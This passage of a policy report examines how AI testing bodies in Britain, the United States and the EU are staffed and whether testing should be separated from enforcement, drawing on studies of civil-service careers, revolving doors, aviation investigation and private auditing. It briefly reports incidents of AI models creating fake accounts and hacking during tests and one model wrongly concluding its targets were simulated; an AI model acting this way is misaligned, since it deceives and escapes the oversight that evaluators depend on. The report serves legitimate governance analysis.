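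So far, the departures have had no obvious effect on what either body publishes. The American center released a model assessment within days of Fall's resignation, and the British institute published its review of the July incident soon after Leung stepped back. But some projects start months before publication, and the public cannot see tests that a body was unable to run. Paul Christiano's presence at the American center may also have mattered more than who was director, because he leads its safety work.

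### Why job security affects expertise

Officials learn about advanced AI at work as well as before they are hired. *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, uses a mathematical model of government careers to explain when officials will make the effort to gain expertise. The model divides officials into zealots, who care about policy, and slackers, who do not. Zealots may work to become experts even though the expertise is useless in other jobs and legislators cannot reward it directly.

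Zealots, the officials who care about policy, will work to gain expertise only if they expect to stay long enough to use it and expect their superiors to let it influence decisions. Slackers, who gain nothing from better policy, will not make the effort even then. A government that wants experts therefore has to offer secure jobs and some discretion. It also has to accept that the officials who put the most work into gaining expertise will often have strong views about policy and will use their discretion to pursue them.

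Suppose that learning to test a new kind of AI system takes an official effort worth 100 units, and that using the skill is worth 30 units a year to that official. If the yearly chance of losing the post is p, and the official works at least one year, the expected return is 30 ÷ p. The return is 300 if p is 10 per cent, but only 60 if p is 50 per cent, which is too little to justify the effort. The official breaks even when p is 30 per cent.

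Now suppose superiors act on only half of the official's findings, so the skill is worth 15 a year. At a 10 per cent risk, the return is 150 and learning is still worthwhile. At a 20 per cent risk, the return is 75 and the official is better off relying on old skills. Ignoring experts can therefore reduce expertise even if nobody is dismissed. The American center's testers were treated this way in June 2026, when officials gave their evaluations little weight and stopped their public reports.

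Fixed contracts have a similar effect. In an American appointment that ends after four years, someone who learns the skill on arrival gains 4 × 30 = 120, but someone who waits a year gains only 90. On a guaranteed six-year contract, learning a new skill is worthwhile in any of the first three years. The EU's contracts are less secure than a guaranteed six-year contract because the Commission has to extend them. Regularly learning new skills matters in AI because a method for testing one generation of models may not work on the next.

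The model fits AI imperfectly, because much of what a tester learns is valuable to companies. A tester who expects to leave in a year may still work hard at finding ways around safeguards, since an AI developer would pay for that skill. But they have less reason to learn how to use secret intelligence about attackers or explain a finding to ministers. Insecure jobs may therefore produce good researchers who are not much use to government.

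### Does political control make agencies less competent?

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis used the same White House budget office scores as Carrigan to compare programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants. The appointees' programmes scored about five points lower on a 100-point scale, after he allowed for differences between programmes and agencies.

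The appointees tended to be better educated and to have worked in a wider range of jobs, but neither predicted a better score. Longer service as head and earlier experience in the same agency both predicted better scores, and career managers had more of each. This suggests that appointees did worse partly because they had too little time to learn the job, as Fall did in three months at the American center.

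The scores also measured a White House office's view of planning and management, so a good score would not show that a laboratory could find dangerous abilities in a model. A new AI body has few insiders to promote, and the British institute succeeded with outsiders, several of whom already knew the technology. Lewis's result therefore supports keeping a good director more than it supports always choosing a civil servant.

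Experts may also leave when the government changes. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis followed the careers of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials left more often at the start of a president's term, especially from agencies whose usual policy views differed from the new president's. Some probably left because they expected to have less influence, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, though others may have put off retiring until after the election.

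Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) used a survey of federal executives to study the link between political influence and learning. Where political appointees had a larger share of the influence over policy, senior civil servants tended to be more willing to leave and to put less effort into building expertise. The survey relied on officials' own accounts, so some may have blamed politics for a decision they would have made anyway.

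The clearest evidence that turnover harms performance comes from Brazilian schools. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco's *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. When the party changed, municipal schools replaced more of their staff and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Scores did not fall in this way at schools that the town did not run.

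The Commerce Secretary can replace the American center's director, much as Brazilian mayors can replace head teachers. British ministers rarely replace ordinary civil servants, so a change of government should do less damage to the British institute. A small team can still be vulnerable if only two or three people know how to run an important test.

### What happens when officials move to industry?

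The hope of a job in industry can make officials lenient, as the offshore safety inspector may have been. It can also make them stricter, because strict work can build a reputation for skill that attracts employers. There is evidence for both effects, in different kinds of work.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied patent examiners, many of whom later join law firms that file patents for clients. They compared examiners' decisions on applications from their future employers with the same examiners' decisions on other firms' applications, and with their colleagues' decisions on applications from those employers. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them.

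The patent examiners were also lenient towards other likely employers, and more so when firms were hiring. The patents they granted in this way later received fewer citations, which suggests lower quality. The leniency extended to firms that never hired them, so friendship with one firm would not easily explain it.

Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They tracked 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher. For example, they recovered more of the losses and more often brought a case against the chief executive. Evidence of softer enforcement was limited and came mainly from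 lawyers based in Washington.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used online CVs to study tens of thousands of careers in bank supervision. More supervisors left for the private sector when banks were doing well, and better-educated supervisors stayed for shorter periods. Movement in both directions between regulators and the private sector also increased when regulators were taking more enforcement action. If banks mainly hired supervisors to reward leniency, one would expect fewer to leave at such times. The pattern fits better with banks paying for knowledge of complicated rules, although it cannot show how any individual supervisor behaved.

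If that explanation is right, supervisors who expect firms to hire them for their knowledge of the rules may prefer complicated rules. A government AI tester could likewise favour an elaborate test that only former testers know how to pass.

The contrast between patent examiners and SEC lawyers probably arises because future employers judge their work differently. An examiner pleases a firm by granting its patents, while a lawyer impresses a firm by winning in court. An AI tester who finds a serious vulnerability is like the lawyer, since developers want to hire people with that skill. A tester who judges whether a model is safe enough to release is more like the examiner. Someone negotiating a job with a developer should therefore not write the overall conclusion about its model, even if their technical findings are excellent.

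There is less evidence about people who move from industry into government. A 1979 study by William Gormley looked at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. Commissioners who had worked in broadcasting voted with the industry somewhat more often than others, but political party predicted votes better. Financial interests are easier to deal with than old loyalties. Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic when the company was worth a small fraction of the roughly $900 billion it might soon reach, according to the New York Times. Few candidates could afford to give up that much, so strict rules on shareholdings could exclude many people who joined AI companies early.

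### Which remedies need a statute?

Governments have several ways to attract specialists or limit their conflicts of interest, and most do not need new legislation.

| Remedy | Where it fits best | Main weakness | Does it need a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay scale | A permanent ministry unit or independent agency | Cannot match the companies | Not in Britain; yes in the US above existing limits, and in the EU |
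| Secondment | A taskforce or a new unit | People return to their employers | Usually not |
| Protected fixed term for the head | An independent agency | Makes the appointment more political | Yes |
| Cooling-off period | Any body that judges companies | Puts off recruits | Not as a contract term; yes as a legal ban |
| Hosting in a research institute | A body that mostly does research | Greater distance from ministers | Usually not |
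| Contracting out | A taskforce or a one-off test | Contractors may also work for developers | Usually not |

Higher pay helps, even when it is below what companies offer. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, reports an experiment in which a Mexican government programme randomly advertised jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on tests of ability and had previously earned more, and they cared no less about public service. These were community development jobs in poor areas, so the experiment does not show how much more a government would need to pay to attract AI researchers.

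American officials have little room to raise pay. The center's top advertised salary matches the ceiling on most federal pay. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* put the highest federal pay scales at about $250,000, still a fraction of what companies offer. MeriTalk reported that the Senate bill on AI innovation would expand the government's authority to hire technical experts and require audits of temporary fellows. The House Science Committee's bill caps the number of specially paid experts. Transformer suggested that putting the center into statute might attract talent by making it more stable. Gailmard and Patty's model would predict the same, as long as the statute protects the center's work as well as its name.

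Secondments are quicker to arrange. The 2023 British taskforce used them to hire within weeks, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs. An American law lets agencies borrow people from universities and many non-profits, but not from ordinary companies. That limit is sensible for a testing body, because an engineer on loan from a company would have to judge their employer or its competitors. Secondees can teach permanent staff new methods, but a body that depends on them loses expertise whenever they leave.

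Fixed terms protect a director only if the law also limits dismissal. For an American agency with executive power, even that protection has been unreliable since *Trump v. Slaughter*. For ordinary testers, it may be more useful to end the rule that dismisses them automatically at the end of their trial period, so that a manager has to give a reason for dismissing them. The rule comes from presidential policy, so a later president could remove it without Congress.

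Cooling-off periods, which delay an official's move to industry, can reduce expertise. Marc Law and Cheryl Long found in 2011 that utility commissioners in American states with such laws served longer and were less likely to join the industry afterwards, but had less expertise. A ban on working for any AI company would be especially hard on testers, who have few other employers in their field.

A narrower rule would do less harm. Since 2004, American law has barred senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from joining a bank they recently examined. An AI body could similarly bar testers from joining developers whose models they had recently assessed, and pay them for part of the wait. Paying six months' salary at the top rate to 15 departing British testers a year would cost about £1.1 million, less than 2 per cent of the institute's budget. Britain could write the restriction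 into employment contracts, though a statute would be easier to enforce against the company that hires the tester.

Putting a body in a research institute frees it from civil service rules, but does not necessarily raise pay. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year security research post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. The AI Security Institute, which is part of a ministry, pays its technical staff at least £65,000. South Korea and Singapore host their safety institutes in research organisations, which puts testers closer to colleagues and laboratories but further from the officials who make decisions.

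Research centres that the government funds and private organisations run are a middle option for the United States. They can pay more than the civil service, and NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which the non-profit MITRE operates. The Commerce Department could probably use such a centre for some AI tests without a new statute, but the department would still need its own staff to choose the tests and understand the results.

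The same is true of ordinary contracts with testing companies. Few organisations can examine an advanced model, and some of them also work for AI developers, so a contract should require them to disclose that work and bar them from judging their own clients. A government with no experts left would struggle to notice when a contractor had run an easy test or which questions it had failed to ask.

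## Should the body that tests models also enforce the rules?

Skilled testers are useful only if they can access the models, which developers can still withhold from the British institute and the American center. A legislature could instead give its testing body the power to demand models and to punish developers that break safety rules. Companies might then tell that body less than they would tell an adviser that cannot punish them.

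Companies have given these advisers substantial access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both bodies several early versions of the filters it uses to block jailbreaks, so that they could look for weaknesses before release. A company that expected a fine for each weakness might have fixed the obvious ones before sharing the filters. But access has been uneven. In 2024 a Commons committee was concerned about suggestions that some developers had not let the new British institute test their models before release, according to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*.

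Aviation offers better evidence that people admit more mistakes to someone who cannot punish them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but of all the airlines' pilots, only its own heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting confidential reports of such near misses in 1975. It handed the scheme to NASA a year later because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has since received about two million reports.

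The FAA also usually waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the pilot promptly reported it to NASA. Pilots therefore report to NASA partly because the FAA can punish them.

A body that only advises may learn of more weaknesses than one that enforces rules, even if it sees fewer models. Suppose developers release ten models in a year and know of ten serious weaknesses in each. They tell an adviser about nine weaknesses per model but let it examine only eight models, so it learns of 72. An enforcer can demand access to all ten, but developers reveal only six weaknesses in each, so it learns of 60. The adviser learns of more weaknesses as long as it sees at least seven models. However, this count treats all weaknesses as equally serious, and a developer might refuse access to the model that worries it most.

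### The model that Britain did not test

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was only for vetted users. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute until after launch (reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

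Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out. In its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, replied for the institute that it still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release just a week earlier.

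The timing invited suspicion because, four weeks before the launch, the institute had disclosed the July incident in which an Anthropic model created fake accounts during a test (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Anthropic did not link the two events (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency*, 2026), and nobody has produced evidence that it withheld its next model in response to the disclosure. If it had, that would be a clear example of a company punishing a tester that depends on its consent.

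Pressure from Washington soon looked like a better explanation. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until American officials had examined them, according to a Politico report summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had reportedly helped to stop the American center's reports in June. Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

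A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, Anthropic may have been following it on 1 September. But the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that week, so either American officials had finished with Astra in time or they applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

The White House reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but declined to promise that the access would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before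 release*, 2026).

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued instead that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years is "unserious".

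A British law would address Newton-Rex's complaint better than McBride's. It could stop a company from deciding on its own to refuse to share a model. But a developer that received a British order to share a model and an American request to withhold it would have to refuse one government, and its headquarters, staff and largest customers are in the United States. Britain's main threat would be to keep the model off the British market, which would also hurt British users.

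### What the Commons committee wants

Two parliamentary committees called for stronger oversight that autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wanted a new body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) focused on the most advanced models. The committee praised the institute's "invaluable work" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, to check companies' safety claims independently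 and to stop a release.

The committee wants a statutory regulator separate from the institute. The institute would continue to test models and do research, while the regulator would enforce the law. Ministers, answering to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. Under this division, the institute's scientists would not have to punish the companies they work with, but the regulator would need enough expertise to understand and question their findings.

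One body could have the power to demand a model and another the power to punish its developer. Parliament could give the institute a right of access and leave fines and bans to the regulator, or let the regulator order a developer to hand a model to the institute. Either way, developers would probably be less frank if they knew that every finding would go straight to the regulator, so the law would have to specify what the institute must pass on. The institute would clearly have to report an imminent danger to the public, but perhaps not a flaw that the developer had already fixed.

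Ministers normally reply to a committee within two months, which would be by 18 January 2027. They do not appear to have replied by early December. The government previously held that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, and some Conservatives agree. In June a former minister told the House of Lords that he did not want a single AI regulator and that existing regulators should weigh AI's risks against growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*).

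Narayan sounded more open to new law in October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used this to argue for institutions with the expertise to act. The inspectors he praised had far more power than the institute does, since they could make rules and sit as magistrates in cases against mill owners. Parliament removed both powers in 1844, so the inspectorate is a precedent for separating powers as well as for enforcement.

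### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The government was meanwhile seeking powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whose main purpose is to protect essential services, such as hospitals and energy supply, from cyberattacks. In August ministers had proposed amendments that would let them bar risky technology suppliers from these sectors, possibly without naming the supplier (Martin, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, 2026). On 19 October they added a clause on AI.

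Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objects that ministers introduced these broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine them.

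The government described the more modest purpose of understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. A week before tabling the clause, the government had also promised to look at how companies could report near misses and how to deal with AI systems that evade human control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

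The clause would give these powers to the government, and later regulations would have to specify which official uses them. Regulators already enforce cyber rules in each sector, so they are more likely than the AI Security Institute to be the enforcers. The institute could still do the testing for them.

The clause would probably not have helped the institute in September. Only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so it was hardly a critical supplier to a British hospital or power station. A bill about cybersecurity might also not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In November, a month after the government tabled the clause, the Commons committee still listed access to models among the gaps in British law.

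### Three ways to divide the powers

Governments elsewhere offer three arrangements to compare with the committee's plan.

| | US aviation | EU | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the product | FAA before approval; National Transportation Safety Board after an accident | AI Office | Private auditors |
| Who can require access | Both | AI Office | The law makes leading developers hire an auditor |
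| Who can restrict or punish | FAA | European Commission | Auditors can only recommend; the American center licenses them |

### A separate investigator: the National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. When it opened in 1967, it made its own findings but was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

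In June 1972 a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Canada and landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA could have ordered changes but accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the door voluntarily. In March 1974 the door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. The factory's records wrongly showed that workers had completed the modifications to that aircraft's door.

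Later that year Congress voted to take the board out of the department. Congress explained in the act that investigators must be free to criticise other agencies, and that no agency can do this properly unless it is "totally separate and independent" from them. The board left in April 1975. The act also required the transport secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days.

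The board can subpoena documents and testimony, so it gets good information without relying on goodwill. Airlines and manufacturers also lend engineers to its investigations, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for companies. But around 2000 the research organisation RAND warned that the companies helping an investigation often have the most to lose from its findings. The FAA also takes part in investigations, so a company cannot assume that what it tells the board will be kept from the FAA.

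Separating the two agencies does not have to slow urgent action. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, while the National Transportation Safety Board took almost 18 months to finish its investigation. An AI investigator would have to work faster. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a report that took a year would describe a model that many users had already replaced.

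Recommendations can take far longer to have an effect. Around 1970, the board began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before a collision. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020. By the board's own count, more than 80 per cent of its recommendations are eventually adopted, but it may avoid making some that it expects others to reject.

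The clearest advantage of separating testing from enforcement is in assigning blame. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the board told the FAA to reconsider its assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. The FAA had accepted those assumptions when it approved the aircraft, so it had an obvious reason not to examine them closely. AI testers can have the same conflict of interest. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), written for the British institute after the July incident, found that Anthropic's model often convinced itself, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. If the institute had also been the regulator, it would have had to decide whether to fine Anthropic for an attack that began in a test the institute had designed.

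Separate bodies duplicate some work. The FAA, for example, needs its own engineers to judge the board's recommendations. Such duplication would be expensive in AI because specialists are scarce. If a new British regulator hired 30 of the institute's roughly 100 technical staff, the country would have no more expertise, and its testing team would be almost a third smaller. The regulator could instead hire a smaller group to review the institute's tests and commission further ones.

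Leaving the Department of Transportation did not protect the board from the president, who dismissed its vice-chair in May 2025. The sign of failure that is easiest to measure would be a growing list of urgent recommendations that the regulator had neither carried out nor rejected with reasons. Another would be a regulator that repeated the investigator's tests before acting, doubling the time each finding took to have any effect.

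### One body for both: the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office examines advanced models, but the European Commission, of which it is part, makes the formal enforcement decisions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

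The AI Office therefore doesn't need a company's permission to examine a model on the European market, and a company that misleads it risks a fine. These powers should get the office more complete information than voluntary cooperation would, but engineers may also be more guarded, because anything they tell the office could become evidence against their company. The enforcement powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how much companies have changed what they share.

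Even in Europe, access to the most sensitive models still involved negotiation. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and lacks its powers, so ENISA's trouble getting access is not a failure of the office. But two EU bodies may examine the same models, and developers may have to explain the same safeguards twice.

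A body that both tests models and enforces the rules can act on its findings without persuading another agency, but it may still act slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved problems that the US Federal Reserve had already identified, about three times the usual number for similar banks. The Federal Reserve had the legal power to force changes, but its supervisors had been slow to use it. It then reviewed its own performance in an unusually frank report, but the public had to trust the agency to judge itself.

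Smith raised a different concern about speed, that regulation delays new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU figure may rise, because it included releases from before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. But Britain had no law on advanced models, so such laws cannot explain its 7 per cent. The difference of four percentage points is therefore a better rough guide to the effect of the EU's stricter rules than the full 11 per cent, though other European laws may account for some of it.

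The debate about the office's independence concerns the Commission more than the office's own staff. The Commission promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most leading developers are based. In September 2025 it postponed a competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner reportedly objected, but imposed the fine, €2.95 billion, a few days later. Critics could cite the delay as proof of political interference, while defenders could answer that the Commission still imposed the fine.

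A separate European agency would be further from trade negotiators, but EU law makes one difficult to create. Since the *Meroni* ruling of 1958, the EU's highest court has limited how much discretion the Commission can delegate to outside bodies. A separate agency might therefore be able to advise the Commission on a fine but not impose one. Being inside the Commission also gives the office access to lawyers who have fought the largest technology companies in court.

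The AI Act adds a partial check, a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a serious risk. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but an alert would make it harder for officials to claim later that nobody had warned them.

The arrangement would be failing if the office identified serious risks and the Commission repeatedly took no action while trade talks were under way. Those cases may stay confidential, so it would be useful to publish the number of alerts and the response times. The arrangement would also be failing if companies gave the EU noticeably less detailed safety information about an AI model than they voluntarily gave the British institute.

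### Private auditors with a public licence

Under the draft Great American AI Act, private auditors licensed by the American center would do most of the examining, and developers could ignore their recommendations.

Private testers can sometimes get access to models that a foreign government cannot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. Private organisations can also expand more quickly than governments. But METR needed Anthropic's cooperation too, and an auditor that developers choose and pay has a strong reason to please them.

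Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the effect of that incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to check their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

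Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, so rechecks would be less reliable in AI. The study still suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor can matter as much as whether the auditor has a licence. Congress could have the center assign auditors and pay them from a common fund paid for by developers.

American accounting suggests that a public supervisor can make private auditors more willing to report problems. The audit firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors of listed companies. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious faults in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, though they choose risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors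 subject to these inspections were more willing to report problems than those the board could not inspect.

Auditors can compromise the body that supervises them. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired staff from the inspection board and obtained its confidential lists of upcoming inspections. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI center that licensed only a handful of auditors would face the same risk, because it would compete with them for the same small group of specialists.

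In a small market, several developers may also rely on the same testing firm, so one firm's mistake can affect them all. IT Pro reported that misconfigured tests at one private firm, Irregular, had led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The center would need to check auditors' methods itself. This would duplicate part of their work, but the duplication would be worthwhile if the center caught such a fault before it affected several developers.

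Blame would be hardest to assign under this arrangement. After a disaster, the developer could say its auditor had approved the model, the auditor could say the developer had hidden something, and the center could say it had only licensed the auditor. The 737 MAX certification produced a similar dispute, even though the FAA kept final responsibility. The law could reduce the problem by requiring each auditor to sign a statement of what it tested and what the developer refused to show it.

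An early warning of failure would be developers switching auditors after critical reports, especially if the new auditors found fewer problems. Another would be a center that rarely disagreed with an auditor and had never withdrawn a licence. If developers kept ignoring serious recommendations without consequences, even accurate audits would not make anyone safer.
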